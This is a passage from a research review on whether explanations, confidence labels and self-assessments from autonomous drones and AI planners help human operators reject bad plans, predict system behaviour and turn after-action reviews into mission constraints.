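| Current route only (first experiment) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Both routes (second experiment) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |

In the first experiment, people accepted about two thirds fewer bad suggestions when the software gave reasons. Adding the age of the information undid most of that benefit. Wright and colleagues think the age made the reasons ambiguous, which encouraged people to accept the software's suggestions. Trust was lowest in the group that performed best, which fits Chen and colleagues' warning against treating higher trust as the goal.

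This is a reason not to add only the time of the wind forecast to the supply drone's explanation. The time is useful to operators who know how quickly forecasts for the ridge go out of date, but others would have to work out whether a forecast that is 6 hours old is still reliable.

The second experiment, with 60 new participants, showed hazards on the detour as well. Even people who received no reasons accepted only one bad suggestion in six, and the differences between the groups were no longer significant. Showing the hazards on both routes prevented most of the errors that reasons had prevented in the first experiment. But the extra information took time to use, and participants without reasons needed about 11 seconds to correctly reject a bad suggestion, compared with 7.5 seconds in the first experiment.

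It isn't clear why reasons helped Wright and colleagues' participants reject bad plans but did not help the Australian students. One possibility is that the convoy task required only one comparison, between the software's reason and the commander's message. The Australian students had to check several symbols and numbers against a map within a time limit.

Another possibility is that people check more carefully when they expect mistakes. A third of the suggestions in the convoy task were bad, compared with a fifth or a quarter of the recommendations in the Australian experiments. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) told participants before each set of missions how reliable the advice would be. The fuller display helped participants reject bad plans when the advice was less reliable. They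 accepted more bad plans when it was more reliable, and the fuller display did not correct this. Planning software good enough for real missions would presumably be wrong much less often than the software in these experiments, so its operators might check its reasons even less.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft showed the other 67 students in their experiment how confident the software was in each plan. The software accurately labelled itself "highly" confident, meaning that it was right 90 percent of the time, or "somewhat" confident, meaning 60 percent. Participants rejected 74 percent of the bad plans with the lower label but only 64 percent of those with the higher one. They also accepted more of the good plans with the higher label. Overall, the labels brought no net benefit, because they made participants more suspicious of plans with the lower label but less suspicious of mistakes with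 the higher one.

### Too much to read

An operator may have to follow several vehicles at once. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame built a display for groups of small drones that help emergency services search for people. If a drone's camera software detects mist, for example, the drone flies lower and slower, and a box on the screen explains the change. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed recordings of simulated missions to 26 students from a course on drone software. When several events happened at the same time, 83 percent could not understand or check them all.

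Agrawal and Cleland-Huang changed the display in response. They put the relevant video frames inside the explanation box so that users could check the evidence without searching the screen. They also showed full explanations only for decisions where the drone's confidence fell below a set threshold. For other decisions, the display only added a coloured border to the drone's information panel.

The threshold gives operators less to read, but it hides the drone's reasons when the drone is confident and wrong. In one recording, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to track it. If the drone had been confident, the new display would have shown only the border and the video. The Australian results suggest that people are already least likely to question confident mistakes. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also recommend giving priority to explanations of behaviour that could endanger the mission.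 A display that used this rule alongside the threshold would be safer than one that relied on confidence alone.

In *Human-agent Explainability*, Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues (2020) showed 27 students a simulation of parcel drones that ran into problems such as low batteries and damaged parcels. Eleven students saw no explanations, eight saw all of them, and eight saw only those above a set priority. The students who saw explanations rated their understanding at a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for those who saw none. Mualla and colleagues concluded that too much detail overwhelmed people and that filtering is often better, but the evidence for filtering is weaker than the evidence for explaining at all. When they asked students whether one viewing had been enough to understand the simulation, the difference between full and filtered explanations narrowly missed statistical significance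 (p = 0.058). They measured how well the students thought they understood, and none of the students had to accept or reject a plan.

Designers could instead let operators decide when they want more detail. The Australian group's 2025 experiments tested this by letting participants open the fuller display whenever they wished. Although it opened immediately and without penalty, participants chose it in only 39 percent of missions in one experiment and 43 percent in the other, and some never opened it. In the first experiment, people chose it more often for missions they rated as difficult, but not for missions labelled high-risk, where a wrong choice cost them more of their bonus. Decisions were no more accurate when participants had the choice than with either fixed display. This approach has a weakness for tasking, because a mission can look easy when the planner has missed something.

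### Judging a plan before launch

Someone planning a mission usually has more than 25 seconds and can phone a colleague or check another forecast, so they may catch more bad plans than these participants did. But replacing a bad plan is harder for them. When the recommended vehicle in the Australian experiments was wrong, the other one was always right, so anyone who rejected a bad plan automatically chose a good one. An operator who rejects the valley route has to find another route, which might be worse.

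Experienced operators may also use the displays differently from these participants. The Australian participants were all students, and Wright and colleagues recruited people through a university whose average age was about 21. The Australian task also left out much of the complexity of managing real vehicles.

Subject to those limits, the convoy experiments offer the most useful lesson for planners, which is to show the operator the facts about every option as well as the reasons for the recommended one. For the supply drone, this would mean showing current wind reports for both the ridge and the valley, preferably from a source that the planner doesn't use. If the operator's only information about the valley comes from the planner, reading its reasons carefully can't reveal the gusts that it missed.

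Operators could also study those facts before seeing the recommendation. In one of the 2025 experiments, participants saw the weights and conditions for six seconds before the advice appeared. With this preview, the fuller display made no significant difference to their sensitivity. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that the preview was one reason, although they had also mixed the two displays within the same block of missions. The experiment had no group without a preview, so it can't show whether looking at the facts first helps people reject bad plans.

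Training should include plans that are wrong for realistic reasons. Instructors should count how many of these plans each operator catches, because an overall score would reward an operator who simply agreed more often. Before each mission, the operator should know how reliable the planner has been in similar conditions, since Gegoff and colleagues' participants made better use of the reasons behind the advice when they knew it was less reliable.

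An operator who finds a flaw in the reasoning doesn't always have to reject the whole plan. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, propose letting operators reduce a drone's autonomy. For example, an operator could require the drone to get human confirmation before tracking a person in weather its vision software wasn't properly trained for. Agrawal and colleagues did not test this design proposal with users. An operator who doubted the supply drone's wind estimate could still approve the valley route, on the condition that the drone turns back if it measures gusts above a set limit.

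## Do explanations help people predict a system and choose missions for it?

In the transparency experiments, people read the reasons for a plan and then judged that plan. DARPA's programme expected operators to learn from explanations of a system's past missions and then decide where to send it next, which is harder. Several of its teams tested whether people can do this.

### Choosing between two supply drones

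The team led by PARC built COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation), whose task comes closest to real mission tasking. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes simulated drones that deliver supplies to units in the mountains. An imperfect AI pilot controls each drone. For each mission, the user decides which of two drones would do better. The risks depend on the terrain, the pilots' flight decisions and the mission's goals.

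COGLE offers "what", "why" and "where" explanations. Suppose one of two drones flies around a wooded peak and the other hits a tree on it. The "what" explanation compares the two flights in words. The "why" explanation relates the difference to the drones' competencies, which the researchers established with counterfactual tests. In this case, the second drone might be poor at estimating the height of trees. The "where" explanation marks the risky trees on a map.

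In the user study, participants chose a drone first and saw the explanations afterwards, so the explanations could help only with later missions. They had a small effect on participants' ability to judge for themselves which drone was better, though the abstract gives no figure. Participants did not learn to weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did.

Stefik and colleagues discuss the difficulty of combinatorial problems, in which the right answer depends on how several factors combine. As an invented example, suppose the wind is strong or light, the load heavy or light, the terrain rough or smooth, the visibility good or bad, and the delivery urgent or not. That makes 2⁵ = 32 kinds of mission. If each factor favoured one drone by a fixed amount, an operator could learn five amounts and add them up. But if a heavy load matters only in strong wind over rough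 terrain, five amounts are not enough. An operator who has reviewed ten missions has seen at most ten of the 32 combinations, and correct explanations of those ten missions may not help much with the eleventh.

Looking back, Stefik and colleagues thought explanations would be more useful before the decision. The software would work out what the mission's combination of factors means for each drone, and the user would only have to judge the result. That is probably right for a task like theirs, but it gives up part of DARPA's original aim, because the operator depends on the software's explanation of each mission instead of learning to choose unaided. In the transparency experiments, explanations of this kind did not consistently help people reject bad plans.

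### Describing a system and predicting it

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 students at Oregon State University with no training in AI tried to predict the choices of a learned policy in a simple strategy game. The policy controlled a tank in the middle of four quadrants and had to attack something in one of them. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target and then saw what the tank attacked. One group saw no explanation. The others saw saliency maps, which show which parts of the input mattered, reward bars, which show which kinds of reward the policy predicted, or both. At the end of the two-hour session, all participants described how the system made its decisions.

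The researchers scored these descriptions against four basic concepts, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none.

Each kind of explanation also helped people notice particular problems or behaviours. During training, the policy had sometimes attacked at random and hit its own side, so it predicted penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking an enemy. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed these exaggerated predictions. Fifteen noticed that the tank behaved differently when it was close to destruction, and ten of them had seen the saliency maps.

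Predictions were much more erratic. No group beat the 25 percent expected from guessing at two decisions, where the tank attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. At four others, at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could add little. At three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. Some of those with both tried to account for everything they had seen, while a participant with no explanation correctly assumed at one of these decisions that the tank would attack the weakest enemy. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

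No group's predictions improved over the session. Fourteen decisions may have been too few for participants to learn from, and the decisions varied in difficulty, which could hide some learning. But every group faced the same decisions, and at the eleventh, the group given both explanations was still predicting worst. That group wrote the best descriptions of the system overall, so a good description is weak evidence that someone can predict what the system will do next.

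*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* found that reward bars helped people judge which rewards carried the most weight in systems that played Pac-Man or drove on a simulated motorway. Adding clips of selected moments gave no overall benefit. However, judging the weight of rewards is easier than answering Oregon State's question, because the bars show the answer almost directly.

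In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State suspected that people struggle to form a coherent picture of a system that has no coherent model of its own. They therefore built a system that looks ahead before acting in a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Of the 22 students they asked to assess a system, eleven saw a tree of possible future moves. The other eleven saw explanations for a system without a look-ahead model, so their tree was only one step deep.

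The researchers counted statements about the system's reasoning that drew on an explanation. The group with the look-ahead tree made 48 and the group without it made 20. Ten of the eleven people with the tree made at least one, compared with five of the eleven without it. These results are encouraging, but the numbers are small. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups, gives p ≈ 0.06 for ten against five. A bigger tree also gives people more to talk about, and the count does not measure whether their statements were correct or whether they could predict the system better. Dodge and colleagues kept the look-ahead design for their later work on a structured review procedure.

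### Knowing when to hand over control

Early studies at Charles River Analytics had a similar result. The company's explanation system, CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), describes which features of a situation caused a decision. *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface* (Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of CAMEL with 22 people who worked with software that detects pedestrians. The explanations raised trust and acceptance but did not make people better at predicting the software's output.

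Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested 18 participants on a system that played the game Amidar. Some participants had a display that showed how accurately the system was estimating its future score, how much the situation resembled its training, and how it would perform if the game changed slightly. They rated their acceptance of the system at 4.02 out of 5, compared with 2.67 for those without the display. Mean trust was 3.32 and 2.6 respectively. This difference in trust is described as significant in the abstract, but the p-value of 0.058 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants also looked at 36 still frames and predicted how three versions of the system would perform. Those with the display did only slightly better, and the difference was inconclusive. The groups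 were very small, and the people with the display had also received about 15 minutes of training, compared with less than five for the others.

Some of the difficulty lay in the Amidar policy itself. It had memorised good moves for familiar positions, so although it seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, its score dropped sharply when the researchers removed enemies or moved the player. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what to do in a scene the script doesn't cover. Explaining such a policy's past decisions can't reveal a general pattern, because it has none. An operator could still learn from this to keep the system close to its training conditions.

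The company's final study produced the best evidence that explanations can improve the choice of when to use a system. Players of StarCraft II defended a base with two groups of five marines. They could command both groups themselves or hand one over to an AI system, which the researchers had designed to fail in about a third of the waves of attackers. Knowing when it would fail could help players score more points, so they had a reason to study the explanations. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguishes handing over a whole task from taking advice, because a system that is handed a task also plans and carries out the actions. In this respect, CAMEL's players were more like operators assigning missions than were the participants who chose between recommended plans.

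After seeing CAMEL's explanations, the players understood the system better, made better choices about when to use it and scored more points. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. Players also found ways to work around the system's failures. One version failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could position their marines to draw enemies out of that quadrant.

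The researchers built that rule into the system themselves, and it fits in one sentence. A learned policy's real failures may involve many factors and have no short description. This success therefore shows that people can act on a simple, accurate account of a weakness when one exists, but not that software can find such an account for a real drone. Charles River's first attempt with StarCraft II used a more complex scenario and had only limited success. Druce and colleagues thought an hour with the explanations was too short for people without an AI background to learn so many kinds of behaviour.

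Players' existing beliefs were also an obstacle to the explanations. Some players gave up on the system after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. One player described the system as going "for the biggest guy", and players attributed elaborate tactics to some behaviour that was as simple as attacking the nearest enemy. The researchers had participants read explanations aloud, reflect on them and compare clear examples of good and bad performance. This training may have contributed to the result, so an operator who receives only the explanations might benefit less.

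### Feeling informed and predicting correctly

Druce's Amidar participants accepted the system more readily without clearly predicting it better. The reverse can also happen. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) divided 120 people into four groups of 30 and showed them clips of a system playing StarCraft II. One group could ask why the system did or didn't take an action, and received a short causal explanation. One explanation was that the system built supply depots because having more would help it destroy more enemy units and buildings.

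Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the system's next action. Those who had seen the short causal explanations were correct about 68 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those who had seen only the clips. But the explanations did not significantly raise participants' ratings of their own understanding or their trust in the system, so questionnaires on these would have missed the improvement.

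This is the clearest evidence here that people can learn to predict a system from explanations of its past behaviour. Participants did slightly worse on the half of the test clips that required them to combine what they had learned from different examples. A more detailed version of the causal explanations did not produce a significant gain over no explanation.

Accuracy also matters, and these explanations probably described the system well, since the causal model behind them predicted the system's action nearly 95 percent of the time. In a simulated walking task, the same method was right only about 57 percent of the time, and explanations that inaccurate might leave people with a worse mental model than they had before. The StarCraft system had only four kinds of action, so its strategy may also have been easier to learn than that of Oregon State's tank, but the two experiments differ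 in too many ways to be sure.

In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), users reported being satisfied with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but give no real reason. Satisfaction was only weakly related to their scores on tests of understanding, which better identified the explanations that helped. The explanations covered social security rules that the users did not know. Experienced drone operators might spot an empty explanation more easily, but probably not when the system has information they lack.

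*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested whether people could diagnose a system's problem rather than predict its behaviour. It reports that 65 percent of answers correctly identified the cause when people had explanations, compared with 27 percent when they had none.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compare several tests that do not depend on people's opinions. Asking people to predict the system's next action is simple, but it may have little practical value when the system takes hundreds or thousands of actions to reach its goal. Researchers can instead ask people to identify the goal from a list, or to say what would have to change for the system to act differently. The last test suits choosing missions well because people have to identify thresholds, such as the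 supply drone's 9 percent risk on the ridge. The explanation must not contain the answer, because the test would then measure only whether people had read it.

A person's performance on the task itself is closer still to what an operator needs, but Gyevnar and Towers note that people can sometimes do a task well without any explanation. A comparison group is therefore essential. The main experiments measured different things, and their results with explanations were as follows (a dash means that the measure was not among the main results):

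| Experiment | Trust, acceptance or felt understanding | Description or mental model | Prediction | Choice of system or when to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stefik and colleagues, supply drones | – | – | – | Slightly better |
| *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tank game | – | Better with both explanations | Erratic | – |
| Tittle and colleagues, pedestrian detection | Higher | – | No better | – |
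| Druce and colleagues, Amidar | Higher acceptance | – | Inconclusive | – |
| Madumal and colleagues, StarCraft II | No significant rise in trust or felt understanding | – | Better | – |
| Druce and colleagues, StarCraft II | – | Better | – | Better |

The two experiments that measured choice seem to disagree, which may be because their tasks differed. COGLE's users had to weigh many interacting factors, while CAMEL's players had to learn a few planted rules. Explanations after a mission may work well when they can point to a few stable weaknesses, and poorly when the better choice depends on the whole combination of conditions.

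### From games to physical machines

In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what people want to know before asking a robot to do something new. A robot foundation model is a learned policy that can attempt many tasks on request. The researchers recruited 112 people online and 14 more for an in-person study with an autonomous robot. The online participants saw real data and videos of robot arms attempting 16 household tasks, such as moving a carrot from a sink to a plate.

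Before each video, participants saw some combination of four pieces of information: the robot's estimated success rate on the task, a likely way it might fail, its success rate on a similar task, and a failure that had occurred on that similar task. In one example, the robot's estimated success rate for moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door was 20 percent, but it had succeeded at a similar task 80 percent of the time, so a person who knew only the 80 percent figure would have badly overestimated the robot.

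Each kind of information made people more likely to feel that they had enough information to assess the robot. Success rates had a noticeably larger effect than descriptions of failures, although participants valued those too. A failure description can also help people prepare, for example by standing ready to catch a vase that the robot may drop. Sheidlower and colleagues took the success "estimates" from real test results, so they were accurate by design, but a robot estimating its own success on a new task could be wrong. The study also measured only whether people felt informed and comfortable, not whether they would have assigned the robot better tasks.

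Learning from past missions would be harder with physical vehicles than in a game. In a simulator, researchers can fly both of COGLE's drones on the same mission and show the user which did better. An operator who sends one real drone may never learn that the other would have been a better choice. Weather and faulty sensors, which the game's designers could leave out, would also make past missions harder to learn from.

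Real operators have advantages too. They know the terrain and the purpose of the mission, and they may train on one system for months, whereas these participants had an hour or two. But experience can also strengthen a wrong belief. CAMEL's players had learned from commercial games what to expect of game AI, much as the Patriot crews had taken a false belief from their training. People can make such mistakes even about simple systems. In *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), nine people watched a simulated agent learning to cross a grid. One inference recorded in the study was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. An operator who made the same mistake about a supply drone might send it over a village, expecting it to avoid the houses.

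COGLE ran into difficulty because too many factors interact, and real missions probably present the same problem because they involve at least as many. CAMEL's success is less likely to be repeated on real missions unless engineers can first describe a vehicle's weaknesses as simply as the researchers could describe the ones they had planted. In a more direct test, trained operators would review the logs of real flights and then assign drones to missions in new conditions. One group would receive explanations and another only success rates for each kind of weather and terrain. Researchers would then compare how many of each group's missions succeeded.

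## How does one mission change the plan for the next?

A review of past missions helps only if somebody changes an order because of it. For the supply drone, getting from one flight to a better order for the next takes six steps:

1. The drone records its flight, including the routes it rejected and the estimates it used.
2. The operator reviews the log with the other people involved.
3. Together they state a finding about how the drone behaves in certain conditions.
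4. The operator turns the finding into a constraint on future missions.
5. Someone tests the constraint in simulation.
6. The operator sends the drone again, and the new log shows whether the constraint worked.

Suppose the drone flew through the valley on Tuesday and arrived 15 minutes late because of strong gusts. The log shows that the planner used a seven-hour-old forecast and estimated a 2 percent risk of loss. A useful finding would be "When its forecast is more than six hours old, the drone may underestimate gusts in the valley." The operator can check the forecast's age before a launch, and later flights can test the finding. "The valley is dangerous" would be a worse finding, because the drone has often flown through it safely. If the log had recorded only the drone's position, the operator would have known that the drone was late but not that its forecast was old.

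One late flight is weak evidence, so the operator should check older logs too. Suppose the drone met stronger gusts than it had estimated on six of ten flights with old forecasts, but on only three of thirty with recent ones. Requiring a new forecast before each launch would then be reasonable.

The Patriot batteries in Iraq show why the fifth step matters. Simulating a false alarm with the launchers on standby and the software in automatic mode might have revealed the danger of this precaution before the F/A-18 was shot down.

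### After-action review

The US Army devised the after-action review in the 1970s. *A Theoretical and Practical Evaluation of the U.S. Army's After Action Review* (Bliss, Minnis and colleagues, 2010) describes it as a way for leaders to ensure that training exercises had documented, standardized benefits for all participants. Hospitals, transport organisations and emergency services later adopted it. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found the method beneficial.

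Those reviews mostly assess people, who can explain what they were thinking and try to do better next time. A drone with a fixed decision model will repeat its mistake until someone changes its software or orders.

Researchers at Oregon State University adapted the review for AI systems. In their earlier studies, participants had to work out how a system made decisions and also how to go about investigating it. Without a set process, as Dodge, Khanna and colleagues point out in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, people may assess the same system very differently just because they approach the job differently. The Oregon State version has seven steps, which a facilitator carries out with one or more assessors:

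1. The facilitator explains the domain, such as the rules of a game.
2. The facilitator explains the system's objective.
3. The facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen at a particular decision.
4. An assessor identifies what actually happened.
5. An assessor describes why it happened.
6. An assessor writes down what they learned from this decision.
7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for each decision, an assessor draws general lessons from all of them.

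At the third step, Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State asked people to predict the system's action before seeing it or any explanation of it. They wanted people to think about what the right action would be, instead of passively going along with whatever the system did. A written prediction also protects against hindsight bias. The researchers did not test the effect of predicting on its own.

In early trials, when people were asked what they would change about the system's decisions, about half of their classified remarks concerned how to get a different result. When they were asked why a series of rounds had turned out as it did, only about 2 percent of classified remarks were about this. Operators need both questions, but the question about changes leads more directly to a constraint.

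Khanna and colleagues then ran a controlled test with 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken a course in AI. A coin toss decided whether each person used the review process. Everyone watched an AI player lose a custom StarCraft II game and looked for problems in two of its decisions, using the same look-ahead tree as an explanation.

The tree contained ten known flaws that had occurred naturally in the system, though the researchers exaggerated some that were too subtle to notice. In one, the system predicted that a building would produce two units in a round when it could produce only one. In another, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent if it bought one marine, but 0.1 percent if it bought two.

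| | With the review process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Problem reports per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten flaws found) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision (share of reports that identified a known flaw) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Precision rose along with recall, which is impressive because more reports usually mean more false alarms. Khanna and colleagues say people using the process were almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of flaws they found was only about three times as high.

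Even with the process, people found on average only about two of the ten flaws, and about eleven of their thirteen reports matched none of the flaws. An operator who turned every such report into a constraint would put many useless restrictions on the drone. This is another reason to check findings against older logs and test constraints in simulation.

It is unclear which part of the process helped. Both groups predicted the system's actions first, so the comparison cannot show whether predicting helped. Only the review group had to explain why the system had acted as it did and say what they would change. They could also label the problems they found, and had to finish each row of the tree before starting another. They also spent significantly longer on the task, although they did not report a significantly higher workload. People whose labels referred to game concepts, AI concepts or arithmetic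 tended to find more flaws, but perhaps people who understood the system better were also more likely to write such labels.

The test supports using a structured review to find flaws. Participants were not asked to choose the system's next task or change its orders, so the test can't show whether their findings would have improved a later mission. Oregon State University reported that two of the researchers, Alan Fern and Margaret Burnett, were looking for partners to help validate the method further.

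### Turning a finding into a constraint

An operator can act on a finding in several ways:

| What the operator changes | Example for the supply drone | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Require the valley | The drone can't switch if the valley becomes more dangerous |
| Area | Ban the gullies, where it estimates wind poorly | Detours take longer |
| Weights | Count each minute as two points | The change affects every choice between time and risk |
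| Weather limit | Ban the ridge in winds above a set speed | The limit depends on a good forecast |
| Abort rule | Turn back if measured gusts are too strong | Turning back may be riskier than going on |
| Choice of vehicle | Send a heavier drone | The other drone may have different weaknesses |

Driverless cars have some of these limits built into their operational design domain, the stated conditions in which they are designed to work.

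Weights need particular care because their effects are hard to see. Suppose the outpost needs an urgent delivery, on a day when the wind puts the ridge's risk at 12 percent. The operator doubles the weight on time, so each minute now costs two points:

- ridge: 2 × 18 + 12 = 48
- valley: 2 × 25 + 2 = 52

The new weight makes the drone take the ridge, which saves seven minutes but adds ten points of risk. The operator wanted the drone to hurry, but the weight can't make it fly faster through the valley. The weight also raises the level of risk at which the drone changes route, from 9 to 16 percent. If the operator forgets to reset it, the drone will keep taking the ridge on windy days when nothing is urgent.

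An operator who knows this sets a wind limit for the ridge before changing the weight, so the drone flies through the valley instead. Out of 100 urgent deliveries in this wind, about 88 would arrive by the ridge in 18 minutes, or about 98 by the valley in 25. The valley is clearly better if the outpost can wait the extra seven minutes.

A planner makes such constraints fairly easy to test. The software that answers "Why not the ridge?" by forcing the ridge into the plan can also ban it. The operator can rerun past missions with the new constraint and see which plans change. Rerunning them also reveals conflicts between constraints. For example, the wind limit and a 20-minute deadline are each reasonable, but together they leave the drone with no route on a windy day. Operators who add a constraint after every bad flight will run into more and more of these conflicts.

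With a learned policy, the operator has fewer options. Engineers usually have to retrain the policy to change the weights, and the policy may have no input for a wind limit. The operator can still use controls outside the policy, such as separate software that enforces a no-fly area or an abort rule. They can also choose another vehicle or cancel the flight.

Constraints must also reach the vehicle in a form its software can use. Aldridge, Errico and colleagues report in *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics* that expert programmers currently have to translate military plans into instructions for autonomous systems, which can take minutes to hours. Their toolset, PETAAR (Planning Execution to After-Action Review), is meant to convert a digital sketch of the plan directly into those instructions. It uses military map symbols that soldiers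 already know, such as phase lines, which coordinate when and where units move.

In a pilot at the US Military Academy at West Point, 22 people each moved four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation. The robots stopped at each phase line until the participant received radio permission to continue. With PETAAR, participants set one waypoint per phase line for the whole group, and the robots kept formation automatically. With the other interface, participants set a separate waypoint for each robot.

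Participants answered 93 percent of questions about the situation correctly with PETAAR and 88 percent with the other interface. They took about the same time with both. The pilot tested planning and execution but not the after-action review, so it doesn't show whether the toolset helps people carry lessons into the next plan. The interface and the robots' teamwork also changed together, so the pilot can't show which of them improved awareness.

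### Letting the system forecast its own performance

After-action reviews cover missions that have already happened. In competence self-assessment, the system forecasts how well it will do on the next one.

DARPA (2019) started its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme because autonomous systems could not give operators real-time feedback when a change in weather or lighting affected the systems' competence. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* lists four contracts from that year, worth $21 million in total. According to DARPA's *CAML*, the programme was meant to help mission planners see which machines were available for a task, decide how much autonomy to give them and adapt the machines' behaviour to the conditions. The programme has since ended.

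Researchers at the University of Colorado and their colleagues have developed a detailed method of self-assessment. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe its main calculation, which for the supply drone would work like this:

1. The operator sets a threshold, such as arrival within 30 minutes.
2. Software simulates the flight many times, using the drone's own decision model and varying the weather.
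3. It compares the spread of arrival times with the threshold.
4. It reports a confidence level between −1 and 1.

Let G be the average number of minutes by which flights beat the threshold, counting late flights as zero. Let L be the average number of minutes by which they miss it, counting punctual flights as zero. In the simplest version of the method,

confidence = (G − L) / (G + L).

Suppose that no drones are lost in 100 simulated flights, and that 80 flights take 25 minutes while 20 meet gusts and take 40. G is 0.8 × 5 = 4 and L is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the confidence level is (4 − 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.33. If the outpost needs the supplies within 26 minutes instead of 30, G falls to 0.8 and L rises to 2.8, and the confidence level becomes −0.56. The drone and its flights have not changed, but they no longer meet the operator's needs.

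The average flight takes 28 minutes, which is within a 30-minute limit, but the average doesn't show that one flight in five is ten minutes late. The confidence level accounts for the size of those delays, but it isn't a probability of success. An operator who counts any late delivery as a failure would do better to ask for the share of flights that arrive on time, which is 80 percent. Israelsen and colleagues also allow for this kind of measure and for a separate threshold for each outcome, so the operator could set another limit for the risk of losing the drone.

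In one experiment, 255 people supervised a simulated doughnut delivery truck that had to avoid a motorcycle gang. Before each run, participants decided whether to authorise or cancel it. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the gang caught the truck, and lost a little if they cancelled. Some saw the software's forecast of the outcome, an assessment of how well its planner suited the task, or both, while a control group saw neither. Those who saw both completed significantly more deliveries than the other groups and reported slightly higher trust. The decision closely resembles real mission tasking because participants had to make it before departure and couldn't take over if things went wrong.

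In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people guided a simulated robot around craters and debris. They could drive the robot themselves or let it drive. Before each task, software ran 100 simulations and reported one of five levels of confidence, from "very bad" to "very good". On that scale, the supply drone's confidence would be "good" for the 30-minute limit and "bad" for the 26-minute one.

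Participants had significantly fewer failures with these reports than without any. They also cancelled more tasks, possibly because the reports showed them which ones were difficult. When the reported confidence was low, they drove more of the way themselves. Their trust in the robot did not rise significantly.

Some participants received labels that the software picked at random, and nobody told them the labels were random. Conlon and colleagues found that people tended to follow the labels whether or not they were accurate. An inaccurate self-assessment could therefore be worse than none, especially for an operator who can't take over once the drone has left.

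Overconfidence is a serious risk because the forecast, like the reasons on a planner's display, usually comes from the same model as the plan. Israelsen and colleagues propose five things for a system to assess: the expected outcome, the quality of its planner's solution, the accuracy of its model, how well its task matches what the user wants, and its past experience. A forecast of a good outcome deserves little weight if the model is inaccurate. But the researchers worked out full calculations for only the first two, and the other three are harder to measure.

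Flight logs can help the operator judge the drone's forecasts. If the drone keeps meeting stronger gusts than its model predicts, the operator has a reason to distrust them. The operator can check the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of success and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose the drone forecasts a 90 percent chance of success on each of ten flights, and six succeed. Its score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33. If it had forecast 60 percent each time, it would have scored 0.24. The score measures only the forecasts, so a drone that forecast certain failure on every flight and always failed would get a perfect score of 0.

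DARPA's programme also required developers to specify how to check the system's self-assessment. The checks had to establish whether it covered every factor that affects competence, described each factor's effect correctly and predicted performance accurately. They also had to establish whether the system then maintained the stated level.

Forecasts can also go out of date during a mission. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes software that compares what a robot measures with what its model predicted, and repeats the self-assessment when something unexpected happens. For the supply drone, strong gusts could trigger a new assessment, and a low result could trigger an abort rule. The operator would have to set that rule before departure, since the drone may be out of radio range when it produces the new result.

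### When an update makes old lessons wrong

Everything an operator has learned about a system applies to the version that flew those missions. Suppose an update to the supply drone's planner makes each percentage point of risk cost 1.5 points instead of one. On a day when the ridge's risk is 8 percent, the scores change as follows:

| | Ridge | Valley | Drone's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 18 + 8 = 26 | 25 + 2 = 27 | Ridge |
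| After the update | 18 + 12 = 30 | 25 + 3 = 28 | Valley |

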